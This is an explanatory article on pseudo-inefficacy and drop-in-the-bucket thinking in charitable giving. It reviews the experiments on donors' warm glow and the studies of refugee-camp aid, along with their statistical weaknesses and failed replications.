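# Pseudo-inefficacy and the drop-in-the-bucket feeling in responses to global threats and AI risk

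## What pseudo-inefficacy means

In the psychology of charitable giving, pseudo-inefficacy is the tendency to feel less good about helping some people after learning of others one cannot help, even though the help still works. It may also lead donors to give less to the people they can help. The psychologists Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and Marcus Mayorga coined the term, which they spell "pseudoinefficacy", in the mid-2010s. Slovic had by then spent years studying why people who would do almost anything to help one child in danger do so little about famines and genocides.

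*Pseudoinefficacy* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2015) describes a survey that showed people photographs of seven children. One, Ofelo, faced starvation and needed food immediately. The other six faced illness from dirty water and needed clean water and medicines. People could give money to a trusted aid organisation for Ofelo, but not for the other six, and were asked how much warm glow, from 0 to 100, they would expect to feel if they gave. They expected less than people who saw one child alone. Yet the presence of the other six didn't change what the gift would do, since the same money would buy the same food, and the six didn't even need food.

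That paper defines pseudo-inefficacy narrowly, as the weakening of a donor's warm glow towards a child she can help, caused by the presence or awareness of children she can't. Elsewhere it describes a change in behaviour as well as feeling, with people withholding vital aid because of "an illusion of ineffectiveness". The definition has broadened further since. *Thinking, good and bad*, Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's final report on a later project of Västfjäll's, describes awareness of large-scale problems reducing the motivation to help "even when help is still possible", and doesn't mention particular people out of reach. A usable definition has to cover both the feeling and the act while keeping what makes the case odd: pseudo-inefficacy is reduced good feeling about, or reduced willingness to give, help that would work, when the cause is awareness of others whom the donor cannot help.

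The inefficacy is "pseudo" because the help works, as the gift to Ofelo does. Västfjäll and colleagues illustrate this with a variation on Peter Singer's thought experiment about a child drowning in a shallow pond. In their version, as you run to the water you see a second child going under, too far out to reach. They ask whether you would be less motivated to save the near child, and whether you should be. They think you plainly should not be, so they call the effect non-rational.

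That verdict fits the act better than the feeling. Seven children in trouble is worse news than one, and a donor who felt no worse on hearing it would seem rather cold. A donor's sadness about the other six is therefore not a mistake. If there is a mistake, it is letting that sadness count against feeding Ofelo, and it does harm only when Ofelo gets less as a result.

Pseudo-inefficacy also requires that the people out of reach really can't be helped. *Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2014), an earlier version of the research, opens with the scene near the end of *Schindler's List* in which Oskar Schindler, surrounded by the 1,100 people he has saved, weeps over the car he could have sold to save ten more. The scene is an awkward illustration because Schindler believes he could have saved those ten. His distress is regret about a choice, so it does relate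 to what he did.

### Warm glow

The economist Andreoni introduced warm glow to explain a puzzle about charity. If a person gives to a food bank purely because she wants hungry people to eat, it shouldn't matter to her whose money pays for the food. If the government taxes her ten dollars and gives them to the food bank, she should cut her own gift by ten dollars, leaving the total unchanged. In work published in 1989 and 1990, Andreoni showed that this result doesn't hold if giving has some private value for the giver. A pure altruist's well-being depends on her own consumption *x* and the total *G* that the charity receives. The well-being of Andreoni's donor, U(*x*, *G*, *g*), also depends on her own gift *g*. Because she benefits from having given as well as from the good the money does, public money displaces only part of her gift.

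Västfjäll and colleagues borrow the idea that people give partly because they expect to feel good about it. They add that the warm glow from the same gift can shrink when the donor is also thinking about other people. If expected glow moves people to give, then less glow should mean smaller gifts. But the researchers concede in their 2015 paper that the link between glow and giving in these situations is "not entirely clear", and most of their measurements in that paper are of the glow.

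### Beliefs that action will fail

Inefficacy is real when the gift does nothing for Ofelo, for example because thieves take the food on the road or the medicine is the wrong one. A donor who keeps her money because she suspects this may be wrong about the facts, but her reasoning is valid.

Perceived efficacy is the belief that action will work, and psychologists distinguish several kinds. Bandura (1982), in *Self efficacy mechanism in human agency*, separated two reasons for giving up. Some people lack self-efficacy, meaning they doubt that they can do what the task requires. Others are sure of their abilities but stop trying because they expect an unresponsive, biased or punitive environment to make their efforts useless. The first group needs skills and confidence, while the second needs its environment to change. Bandura describes the second case in terms of outcome beliefs; research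 on health and risk messages usually calls the belief that a given measure works "response efficacy". A third kind is collective efficacy, a group's shared belief that its members can succeed together at what none of them could do alone. It is more than the sum of the members' self-confidence, since talented people who work together badly may have good reason to doubt their team.

For a donor, these are three ordinary questions. Can I spare the money? Will the food reach the child? Could all of us together end hunger in that district? In the survey about Ofelo, the answer to the second is yes, and the answer to the third doesn't affect whether Ofelo eats. A donor could agree with all of this and still feel less warm glow. The name "inefficacy" is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests a false belief about what help achieves, while the 2015 paper mostly measures a feeling.

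### Small shares and large numbers

Drop-in-the-bucket thinking is easier to mistake for pseudo-inefficacy, because the help works in both cases. The donor judges the help by how small it is beside the whole problem instead of by what it achieves. She compares the number of people helped with a reference group, meaning everyone at risk, so the same achievement looks different when the reference group changes. In a well-known study, people were keener to send water that would save 4,500 refugees when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. Psychologists call this preference for large shares over large numbers proportion dominance.

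One child in seven is hardly a drop in the bucket, and Västfjäll and colleagues report that people gave less and felt less good about giving even when they could help one child of two. If that result holds up, the effect can't be fully explained by how small a share of the children a donor can help.

They also claim that pseudo-inefficacy differs logically from proportion dominance. In studies of proportion dominance, they argue, it is normally legitimate to consider the reference group, whereas their own participants read that the other children were beyond help and so had no reason to consider them. But Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013), in *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, had taken a stricter view of proportion dominance, arguing that knowing about people one cannot help should not put anyone off helping the rest, whatever the share. Two of the 2015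 paper's three authors also co-wrote the 2013 paper, so they are partly disagreeing with their own earlier view. The stricter view seems right for separate lives, since saving 4,500 people is worth the same whatever the size of the camp. It is less obviously right where the benefit depends on the share, as with a threshold good, which arrives only once enough people have contributed.

Psychic numbing, the weakening of feeling as the number of victims grows, is also different from pseudo-inefficacy. In his public talk *The Arithmetic of Compassion*, Slovic attributes it to a system of quick feelings that "can't count". Going from no victims to one feels enormous, but going from 87 to 88 feels like nothing, though it is also one life. When the reported number of dead in Darfur rose from 200,000 to perhaps 300,000, the extra hundred thousand barely registered. A rescuer able to save all 88 people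 would still be prone to numbing, whereas pseudo-inefficacy is supposed to appear when even a single child is beyond reach.

Pseudo-inefficacy is often discussed alongside the singularity effect and compassion fade. The singularity effect is the tendency to feel more for one identified victim than for a group of victims, and to give that victim more. Compassion fade is a decrease in feeling as the number of victims grows. Västfjäll and colleagues write that a numbed person values two lives at less than twice the value of one, whereas a person whose compassion fades may value two lives less than one.

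Outside the laboratory, these influences tend to occur together. Västfjäll and colleagues mention a charity that printed the figure of 3 million people in need above a photograph of a starving child, and they think the number probably put many donors off. It may have, but it would have made the group in need seem larger, made the gift look tiny and reminded readers of people they couldn't help. We couldn't tell from a drop in donations to that appeal which of the three was responsible. Separating them takes experiments that change one and hold the others constant.

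### Judging one thing alone, or two side by side

People may judge an option differently when they see it alone (separate evaluation) than when they see it alongside others (joint evaluation). Västfjäll and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment on dinnerware by Christopher Hsee and his co-workers. One set was small and complete. The other had all the same pieces, plus some more intact ones and some broken ones. Among people who saw only one set, those shown the small one offered more. People who saw both offered more for the larger set, which is sensible, since a buyer can throw the broken pieces away.

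If a bias disappears in joint evaluation, it seems to arise because people struggle to judge how good something is with nothing to compare it to. Västfjäll and colleagues argue that pseudo-inefficacy persists in joint evaluation. In their studies, people who rated cases like Ofelo's one after another still gave lower ratings when another child was out of reach, although they could see that they were helping one child either way. The researchers therefore compare pseudo-inefficacy to a visual illusion that persists after the viewer has measured the lines.

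They also suspect a common cause, namely that people average their impressions when they should add them. The crockery shows averaging clearly, because a broken plate is worth about nothing, so it can't reduce a total but does lower a mean. But sadness about the six children has negative value, so it would lower a sum as well as an average. The loss of warm glow is therefore compatible with averaging but doesn't establish it.

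### A fast form and a slow form

The 2014 working paper divides pseudo-inefficacy into two forms, based on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In the fast form, a donor sees a few identified people, some of them beyond help, and sadness dampens her warm glow almost immediately, without any arithmetic. In the slow form, she reasons about large numbers. She works out what share of the need her gift would cover, or pictures a drop falling into a bucket, and is likely to feel despair or hopelessness.

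This explains why the authors sometimes contrast drop-in-the-bucket thinking with pseudo-inefficacy and sometimes treat it as a part of pseudo-inefficacy. On the two-form scheme, drop-in-the-bucket thinking is one way to arrive at pseudo-inefficacy. Somebody who reasons "this is a drop in the bucket, so why bother" about a gift that would save a life has arrived there slowly, while somebody looking at Ofelo and the six has arrived there without that reasoning.

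The fast form has more support than the slow one. Västfjäll and colleagues designed their experiments around the fast form. They arrived at the slow form by rereading two older, seemingly unrelated studies that Slovic had written with other colleagues, including the refugee camp study. The published 2015 paper names only the fast form. Västfjäll returns to the idea in *Pseudoinefficacy in voluntary resource allocation*, the final report on a Swedish research project, which describes a framework in which the effect can arise through feeling or analysis, and people can counter it through either. People also differ in how they respond. The working paper describes a group of participants who said that the children they could not help made them want to help more. The researchers did not know whether such people would respond as well to millions of strangers as they had to six photographs.

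The slow form matters for global threats, where the numbers are large and hardly any victims are known by name. A postscript to the working paper already applies the idea to the civil war in Syria. It responds to an American official's remark that the United States couldn't fix the country by arguing that perhaps it couldn't, but it could protect millions of people there. This is Ofelo's case on a larger scale, since a safe zone would feed and shelter particular people even if it left the war unresolved. The postscript grants that intervention carried legitimate risks, including the deaths of soldiers and aid workers. One remark can't show whether the official was discouraged or had weighed those risks and decided against intervening.

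In *The Arithmetic of Compassion*, the summary of a project that began in 2014, Slovic and Västfjäll go much further and call pseudo-inefficacy "central" to decisions about climate change and other threats to health and the environment. The studies they proposed there were about humanitarian aid. Västfjäll's report on the Swedish project lists as an open question whether the effect occurs even in organisations that distribute aid. Those organisations are much closer to the original experiments than a government negotiating over warheads or a company deciding whether to delay an AI system.

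A household that gives up flying, or a state that dismantles some of its missiles, can't point to one person, like Ofelo, who is alive as a result. At best it slightly reduces a risk that everybody shares, and sometimes it achieves nothing unless enough others do the same. The feeling of inefficacy is "pseudo" in the survey about Ofelo because the survey could stipulate that the help works, which nobody can do for nuclear war, climate change or AI. It is unclear whether an effect found with photographs of children and small donations carries over to threats that are shared, uncertain and preventable only by many actors together.

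## Experiments with a few named victims who cannot be helped

Most of the evidence for pseudo-inefficacy comes from seven experiments that Västfjäll and colleagues published in 2015. Each compares how people feel about helping a child shown alone with how they feel when other needy children are shown beside her. Only one also measures donations. Two more experiments, both involving donations, appear only in the 2014 manuscript.

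### One child, or one of two

For Study 1, the researchers recruited 94 students at Göteborg University in Sweden. After an unrelated survey, each student received seven ten-kronor coins, an envelope and a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. For 43 students, the letter described one child, either a seven-year-old girl called Rokia or a nine-year-old boy called Moussa. The other 51 read about both children and learned that their money would go to one or the other.

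Students who read about one child gave an average of 26.5 kronor, compared with 20.2 for those who read about two. The single-child group also felt better about donating (3.7 versus 3.1 on a scale from −1 to 5). Both differences were statistically significant, which by convention means that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in twenty.

Drop-in-the-bucket thinking is unlikely to explain the smaller gifts when half the children can be helped, but other explanations are possible. The students may have disliked not knowing which child would get their money. The singularity effect also predicts smaller gifts when a second child appears, whether or not that child can be helped.

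The researchers also asked how likely the donation was to make a real difference. Students who saw two children rated this a little lower, at 2.1 against 2.4 on a five-point scale. The researchers considered the gap too uncertain to count (p = 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8 times in 100). However, it is about 0.4 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers spread), compared with about 0.5 for the gap in donations. Both figures are recalculated from the printed averages. Some students may therefore have given less because they doubted that the money would work, which would be an ordinary belief about efficacy, and Study 1 can't rule this out.

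It is also unclear whether the 26.5 and 20.2 kronor were real money. The students had coins and an envelope, but the paper describes the measure as a number they circled and calls the donations "hypothetical" in its discussion section.

### Children who are plainly out of reach

Study 2 addressed the uncertainty about who would benefit, using another 104 Göteborg students. One group of 37 saw a girl named Nayani, who would probably not survive without help. A second group of 34 saw Nayani and six other named children, and read that Nayani was the one they could help. The remaining 33 saw all seven children without learning which one they could help.

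On a scale from 0 to 7, expected warm glow was 3.3 for Nayani alone and 2.5 for Nayani beside the six. Compassion for her was also lower beside the six, at 3.2 compared with 4.1. This is the clearest difference between groups in the paper, though the pictures may have contributed to it, because Nayani appeared in colour and the six others in faded black and white. The researchers worry that the fading weakened people's feelings about the six, but a faded grey portrait can also suggest that the child is dead.

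The students who didn't know which child they could help were in much the same position as the two-child group in Study 1. Their warm glow (2.9) did not differ reliably from that of the students who saw Nayani alone, but their compassion was lower.

Study 3, the survey about Ofelo, the starving boy, had 543 American participants, a far larger and more varied group than the classes of students. Everybody rated five cases, but different people saw different cases first, so their first answers can be compared between groups. Average warm glow, out of 100, was 54.9 when people could help one child and saw no others, 50.8 when they also saw one child they couldn't help, and 47.1 when they also saw six they couldn't help.

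Västfjäll and colleagues describe this as a linear decrease, but it is linear only across the three conditions, not in the number of children. The first unhelped child lowered the average by 4.1 points, and the next five together lowered it by 3.7. If that pattern is real, people are about as numb to additional bad news as we would expect from psychic numbing.

The results for people who could help two children fit the theory less well. When there were only two children, people expected an average warm glow of 55.8. When there was also a third child they couldn't help, the average was 60.4, the highest of the five groups. That increase and several of the decreases could easily be due to chance.

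### When the same person rates every case

Comparing each person's ratings across conditions gives clearer results. Among the 502 people in that analysis, warm glow fell from 53.6 with nobody out of reach to 49.6 with one child out of reach and 45.4 with six. When two children were helped, it fell from 53.7 to 51.4 if a third child was out of reach. These drops are about as large as those between groups but much less likely to be due to chance, because the comparison isn't affected by some people giving high ratings to everything.

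Studies 4a and 4b took this further. In a University of Oregon classroom, 143 students used voting handsets to rate four cases in a fixed order. First they could help six children but not a seventh, then two but not a third, then one but not a second, and finally one child with nobody else in view. Another 48 students did the same alone at a computer. In both versions, warm glow fell as the number of children helped fell from six to two to one, then rose to its highest point for the child alone. The difference between the last two cases was significant in the computer version. (The classroom handsets didn't record who had pressed what, so there is no test for that version.)

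The researchers rest much of their claim that pseudo-inefficacy persists in joint evaluation on these ratings.

But the ratings may also have changed because participants were trying to give sensible answers. If the only change between two screens is that a child disappears, a participant may suppose that the researcher wants to know how much the child matters. It might also feel callous to report the same warm glow when a neglected child is also shown. Västfjäll and colleagues consider whether students in the classroom cared about their reputation, and they answer that students working alone gave similar ratings, but a student working alone can still guess what the experiment is about.

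The most striking claim from these two studies is that people expected a much warmer glow from helping one child alone than from helping six children while a seventh went without. Study 3, which had ten times as many people as the computer version, gives that claim little support. When the same people rated both cases, helping one child alone scored 53.6 and helping two with a third out of reach scored 51.4. When separate groups rated each case, the order was reversed. The claim also depends on a single victim moving people more than several do, which doesn't always happen. *The elusive power of the individual victim*, a 2018 study, found no difference in effectiveness between charitable appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

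### Shapes, sharks and bad feelings

Study 5a tested whether the six extra photographs lower warm glow by distracting people from the child they can help. Of 148 Göteborg students, some saw one child alone, some saw her beside six children they couldn't help, and some saw her beside six neutral shapes. The unhelped children lowered warm glow, but the shapes made no significant difference. The students also felt worse looking at the six children than at the shapes, and those who felt worse about the children tended to expect less warm glow from helping (a correlation of 0.32). How they felt about the shapes was unrelated to warm glow.

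This is evidence against the distraction explanation, but weaker evidence than the paper suggests. The paper compares each group with the students who saw one child alone, and doesn't report whether warm glow differed between the shapes group and the six-children group. Those two groups could differ little from each other even if only one of them differed significantly from the one-child group.

Another 104 students took part in Study 5b, which replaced the shapes with unpleasant pictures, such as one of a shark. The pictures made people feel about as bad as the unhelped children did (−0.53 and −0.54 on a scale from −2 to 2), and lowered warm glow by about as much.

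Västfjäll and colleagues see this as support for their explanation, since bad feelings from any source should reduce the good feeling of helping. It does support that, but it also makes the effect less distinctive. A shark isn't someone the donor has failed to rescue, and it doesn't affect how much her help achieves. If a shark reduces the good feeling as much as six children who go without help, the children may matter only because they are sad to look at, and not because they make the donor feel ineffective.

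### Averaging and adding

The researchers' preferred explanation is that people average their feelings. Suppose *h* is the feeling about the child who can be helped and *u* is the feeling about the children who can't. If *w* and *v* are the weights that a person gives to each, the overall feeling *R* is a weighted average:

*R* = (*w* × *h* + *v* × *u*) / (*w* + *v*)

Suppose a donor feels +60 about helping Ofelo and −20 about the six other children, and the first feeling has three times the weight of the second. Her overall feeling is (3 × 60 − 1 × 20) / 4, or 40, so knowing about the six children reduces her warm glow by a third.

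Simple addition also gives 40, since 60 − 20 = 40. Something mildly pleasant would distinguish averaging from adding. If, instead of the six children, the donor sees something she rates at +20, adding takes her up to 80, but averaging takes her down to (3 × 60 + 1 × 20) / 4, or 50.

Most of the precedents that Västfjäll and colleagues cite are of this kind. Besides the dinnerware with broken pieces, they describe shoppers who preferred an excellent bed alone to the same bed with a moderately nice chest, and rhesus monkeys that preferred a favourite food alone to the same food with something they liked less. They also cite the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information. For example, an employer might put less weight on an applicant's excellent exam results after reading about her taste in music.

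But Study 5a happens to include a test that distinguishes averaging from adding, and the result doesn't favour averaging. The students rated the shapes as mildly pleasant (+0.31). If people average, including six such shapes should lower warm glow, just as the chest lowered the appeal of the bed. The dilution effect also predicts a drop, because the shapes are irrelevant. Warm glow did not drop significantly.

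If people average their feelings, the shapes' irrelevance to the child can't explain why they got no weight, because the shark was irrelevant too. Unpleasant pictures may plausibly get more weight because they seize attention, but then the weights have to change with each result. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, acknowledge that the weights are unknown and that people don't always combine feelings by simple rules such as averaging.

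The same review proposes that unrelated moods matter less when the feeling about the person in need is strong. In a donation study it describes, people in a good mood gave more than people in a bad mood, but only when the recipient was an unidentified victim. Mood made no such difference when the recipient was a named child in a photograph. This seems at odds with Study 5b, where unrelated pictures lowered the warm glow people expected from helping a photographed child. However, the studies differ in several ways, including that the donation study measured gifts and Study 5b measured expected feelings. Unpleasant pictures may well change what people say they would feel without changing what they give.

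### People who wanted to help more

The two experiments that the published article leaves out bear directly on giving. Västfjäll and colleagues explain in the manuscript that during pilot tests, some people who saw six children they could not help reported a very warm glow and offered large donations. To sort people by their reactions, they therefore asked participants two questions. The first was whether thinking about the children they could not help had demotivated them, and the second was whether seeing those children had made them feel bad and motivated them to help to feel better.

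In Study 6a, 662 Oregon students saw one child they could help and six they couldn't, and imagined having $25 to give. Based on their answers, the researchers classed 203 as demotivated, 190 as motivated and 269 as neither. The motivated students expected more warm glow than the demotivated students (72.2 versus 60.0) and offered more money ($14.24 versus $9.45).

Nearly as many students said the six children motivated them as said the six demotivated them. Of the 353 Americans in Study 6b, whose average age was 43.5, 80 were motivated, 51 were demotivated, and 222 were neither. A master's thesis by Mayorga, cited in the manuscript, found that students who reported demotivation scored higher on neuroticism and had more trouble managing bad feelings. Perhaps both groups feel distress at the six children, and some people relieve it by giving while others turn away.

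Study 6b also varied what had happened to the six. Half the participants read that nobody could help them, and half read that other donors already had. The researchers promised to pay a random selection of the stated donations to Save the Children from their own funds. The demotivated group gave the least when the six went without help and much more when others had helped them. The motivated group gave the most when the six went without help, and its warm glow was lower when others had helped them. When others had helped the six, all three groups gave similar amounts.

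Across all participants, though, the manuscript reports that average donations did not differ significantly according to whether the six children had received help. The unhelped children seem to have changed who gave more and who gave less without clearly changing the total, which is what a charity would mostly care about.

Even the split between groups is hard to interpret. Neither experiment included a child shown alone, so we can't tell whether the demotivated people gave less than they otherwise would have or the motivated people gave more. The groups are also based on self-reports, and someone who gives little for other reasons might still agree that the six children put her off. In Study 6b, the questions about children "that I could not help" also make little sense for participants who had just read that other donors had helped all six. The people who called themselves demotivated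 in that condition may therefore differ from those who did so in the other condition, which could explain part of the reversal.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on bad feelings. When participants in Study 6b rated how the six unhelped children made them feel, the average was +0.34 on a scale from −2 to 2, which is less pleasant than the +1.61 for children whom others had helped, but not negative.

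### How strong the numbers are

The table below compares the main differences between groups in the 2015 article. The p-values for Studies 2 and 3 and the sizes of all the drops were recalculated from the printed averages or test results.

| Comparison | People in the two groups | Drop in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation: one child, or one of two (Study 1) | 43 and 51 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
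| Warm glow: Nayani alone, or beside six (Study 2) | 37 and 34 | 0.76 | 0.002 |
| Warm glow: one child alone, or beside six (Study 3) | 137 and 110 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Warm glow: one child alone, or beside six (Study 5a) | 44 and 54 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Warm glow: one child alone, or beside six (Study 5b) | 35 and 26 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

Every difference goes in the predicted direction, but the largest study found by far the smallest drop, with a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In Study 3, the drop between no unhelped children and one is only 0.13 standard deviations, with a p-value of about 0.33. The article marks the averages of 54.9, 50.8 and 47.1 as all significantly different from one another, but the printed averages and standard deviations don't support this.

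The overall test for Study 3 also has problems. The article reports it with 1 and 540 degrees of freedom. These depend on the number of groups and people compared, and five groups containing the 513 people in the article's table would give 4 and 508. The test statistic, 2.39, matches the table, so this looks like a clerical error. With the corrected degrees of freedom, the p-value is almost exactly 0.05. But about 40% of the variation between groups comes from the unexpectedly high warm glow of people who could help two children but not a third. A test of only the three groups who could help one child gives a p-value of about 0.17.

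Several other results are close to the 0.05 threshold for significance. When recalculated, the p-values for the overall tests in Studies 5a and 5b are both slightly above 0.05, but the article prints them as equal to 0.05. It also gives a p-value of 0.92 for the comparison between the shapes and the child alone, although the printed test statistic implies about 0.37. These discrepancies don't show that the effect is false, but they make the exact figures hard to trust.

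A run of small studies with p-values just under 0.05 is worrying for another reason. If the true drop is about a quarter of a standard deviation, as in Study 3, an experiment with 45 people in each group would detect it only about one time in five. Four successes out of four in the Swedish student samples would then be very unlikely. The effect may be larger among those students or with those pictures, or there may have been other experiments or analyses that didn't find it and that nobody published.

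Västfjäll and colleagues would reply that their argument doesn't depend on any single result. The effect recurs among Swedish students, American students and a broader American sample, whether different people rate the cases or the same people rate them all. Västfjäll reports that the later Swedish project ran more than 30 experiments and field studies, and he lists the role of bad feelings among its most important results. This consistency is some evidence for the effect, and the ratings by the same people in Study 3 are hard to dismiss as chance. The results establish fairly well that people report a little less warm glow when they also see children they can't help, but not that they give less.

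### Attempts to repeat the result

The most informative attempt to repeat the finding is Mayorga's (2019) doctoral dissertation, *An Introspection Intervention for Perceived Inefficacy in Charitable Giving*. Mayorga, one of the effect's discoverers, predicted that it would appear again, but it didn't. Slovic chaired the dissertation committee, so neither man had an obvious reason to want the replication to fail.

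Mayorga showed 605 Americans a short Save the Children video about a starving baby in Yemen. Half also saw a photograph of other children and read that "countless more" were at risk, and that some were fleeing violence and often couldn't receive aid. Participants then rated their warm glow and chose how much of a $100 prize they would donate if they won it.

People who saw only the baby expected a warm glow of 58.5, and people who also learned about the other children expected 61.7. Their average donations were $45.26 and $49.58, respectively. Neither difference was significant, and both went in the opposite direction from the prediction. Some participants did a thinking exercise before answering, which might have interfered, but the results for those who didn't do it didn't support the theory either. In that group, expected warm glow was 60.3 for those who saw only the baby and 60.1 for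 those who also learned about the other children.

The study was also large enough for its null result to be informative. Recalculated from the printed averages, the 95% margin of error allows for a drop in warm glow of at most about one point out of 100. The drop in Study 3 of the 2015 article was nearly eight points.

Mayorga's study was not an exact replication, however. The original experiments showed a few named children next to the one who could be helped, while Mayorga used a moving video of a baby and a large, anonymous group. Perhaps the baby aroused such strong feelings that people hardly noticed the others. Or perhaps the fast form of pseudo-inefficacy needs individual faces and names. If so, the effect is narrower than originally suggested, and it is harder to apply to disasters that most people know only as large numbers.

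Mayorga's second experiment, with 384 people, was about blood donation and also found no effect on warm glow. It is a weaker test because the added material, a photograph of somebody giving blood and some facts about how much blood patients need, didn't mention patients whom donors couldn't help.

There is very little evidence from outside the original group. Tommasi, Morandini and colleagues, psychologists at the University of Verona, had no part in the earlier experiments. In *Why Donate and for What?* (2022), they proposed testing whether pseudo-inefficacy makes people less likely to donate and whether it makes their donations smaller, but the paper is a research plan and contains no data. No independent or preregistered replication of the experiments with named children appears to have been published, although a short search could have missed one.

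## Experiments on helping a small share of a large number

The evidence that people undervalue help for a small share of those in need is much stronger than the evidence for pseudo-inefficacy. In the experiments on small shares, the beneficiaries are usually anonymous, and thousands of people may go without help. Researchers keep the number of people saved the same, or nearly the same, and vary the size of the group they come from.

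### Water for two refugee camps

In the summer of 1994, after more than a million Rwandans had fled into neighbouring Zaire, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine they were officials in a small developing country, choosing between programmes of about equal cost (*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, 1996). One would repair roads and another would create jobs. Two others would each send clean water to Zaire and save 4,500 refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. That was 41% of the smaller camp and 1.8% of the larger one.

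The students compared each water programme with the roads and with the jobs, but not with the other water programme, on a scale from −6 to +6. On average they leaned towards the small-camp programme (+0.45) and slightly away from the large-camp one (−0.20), a statistically reliable but modest difference. Nearly all the students then confirmed that both programmes would save the same number of people. Yet when asked directly at the end, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference, and 14% chose the larger camp.

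A second experiment produced a bigger effect. In it, 162 University of Oregon students each rated eight versions of a decision about sending a water-purification plane, which could keep about 1,500 patients alive. The plane would meet 45% of the patients' need for water in a camp of 11,000 and 2% in a camp of 250,000. On average, the students rated the plane's benefit at 6.46 out of 8 in the small camp and 4.54 in the large one. They would have sent it to the small camp 93% of the time and to the large camp 59%.

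Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also varied whether the plane's equipment was certain to work or had only a 60% chance of working. The unreliable plane would save 40% fewer people on average, but participants rated its benefit only 0.34 points lower. They rated the benefit 1.92 points lower when the camp was larger, even though the number of people saved was the same.

In a third experiment, 165 students imagined running a medical charity. A research institution wanted $10 million for a new treatment, and the students gave the minimum number of lives the treatment would have to save in a year to deserve the money. They answered for diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 65% of the students set a higher minimum when the disease killed more people, and the medians in that group were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000 lives. They were in effect willing to pay about $1,100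 per life saved for the smallest disease and $100 for the largest. Another 28% gave the same minimum for all three diseases, with a median of only 100 lives.

Insensitivity may not explain all of this. A student might expect $10 million to save more people when a disease is widespread, and so hold that treatment to a higher standard. The share mattered much less when the same students ranked three specific treatments, which would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, 15,000 of 160,000 or 20,000 of 290,000. Most students ranked them by the number saved, and only about 16% by the share.

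Other researchers found similar effects with other risks. Bartels and Burnett (2011), in *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking*, describe a 1997 experiment by Jenni and Loewenstein about a programme that would save two pedestrians a year. People viewed it more favourably when told that four people a year died at the intersection than when told that 1,700 a year died in road accidents across Pennsylvania. Baron reported similar results in the same year. In a study of airport safety by Slovic, a measure that would save 98% of 150 lives drew more support than one that would save 150 lives, even though it would save three fewer.

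People in those studies saw only one description each, so nobody knowingly gave up lives. Bartels (2006) instead had participants choose between saving 225 of the 300 people whom an anthrax attack would otherwise kill in one city and saving 230 of 920 in another. Nearly half chose to save the 225, even though they could see that this meant saving five fewer people.

### When the share overrides the number

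A simple formula shows how much weight on the share it takes to produce such choices. Let *n* be the number of people saved, *N* the number at risk, and *k* the weight that somebody gives to the share. The value *V* of a programme is then

*V* = *n* × (*n* / *N*)^*k*

If *k* is 0, only the number saved matters. If *k* is 1, saving the same number of people from a group twice as large is worth half as much.

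Both camp programmes save 4,500 people, so any *k* above 0 favours the small camp. To see how many lives the preference could cost, suppose the large-camp programme could save more. It becomes as valuable as the small-camp programme when it saves

*n* = 4,500 × (250,000 / 11,000)^(*k* / (1 + *k*))

That is about 6,000 people if *k* is 0.1, about 12,700 if it is 0.5, and about 21,500 if it is 1. Somebody whose *k* is 0.5 would therefore save 4,500 people in the small camp rather than 12,000 in the large one, which is 7,500 fewer than they could have saved.

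In the anthrax choice, the numbers saved are so close that a very small weight on the share, a *k* of just over 0.02, is enough to prefer 225 of 300 to 230 of 920. Preferring 10,000 of 15,000 to 20,000 of 290,000 takes a *k* above 0.31, and most of the students who ranked the three treatments did not have that preference. Yet the 65% who demanded more lives saved for bigger diseases gave median answers that imply a *k* of about 4. Those two majorities must overlap, so some students gave the share heavy weight in one task and little in the other. The formula can describe a single judgement, but *k* doesn't seem to be a fixed feature of a person's values.

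### Statistics beside one child

The camp experiments measured opinions about spending somebody else's money. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) measured gifts of real money in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people on a university campus in Pennsylvania $5, in one-dollar bills, to complete a survey about technology. They then gave each person an envelope and a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children.

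In the most relevant experiment, 159 people read one of three letters. Those who read about Rokia, the seven-year-old from Mali who later appeared in the first Swedish experiment on pseudo-inefficacy, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read only statistics about hunger in Africa, including 3 million children short of food in Malawi and 11 million people in urgent need in Ethiopia, gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so adding the statistics reduced the average gift to Rokia by 40%.

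Small and colleagues had predicted this because they thought the figures would remind donors of the many victims who would get no help. This idea is very close to pseudo-inefficacy, a term coined years later. They also considered drop-in-the-bucket thinking as an explanation. But the figures may have had other effects. They made the letter longer and drier, and no group read an equally long letter without them. They might also have made it seem unfair to single out one girl, or led readers to think that hunger was a job for governments. And they may have reduced warm glow by making readers sad.

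The figures were for Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia, but Rokia lived in Mali, so she didn't clearly belong to the group they covered. Readers who saw her as one of many millions had to construct a larger group that included her.

Small and colleagues suspected that numbers put people in a calculating frame of mind, which weakens sympathy. They tested this by giving 165 people either arithmetic problems or questions about their feelings before the letter arrived. People who had done arithmetic gave Rokia $1.19 on average, and those who had described their feelings gave her $2.34. Gifts to the anonymous victims hardly differed ($1.54 and $1.45). The problems were about things like the speed of a moving object, so they can't have made a donation look small beside a famine. Changing how people think can evidently reduce gifts by about as much as the statistics did.

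Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. A short lesson about people's tendency to react more strongly to individuals than to statistics reduced gifts to Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36 but barely changed gifts to the anonymous victims. Small and colleagues conclude that the reference group's size probably contributes to the difference between the two kinds of appeal but can't explain all of it.

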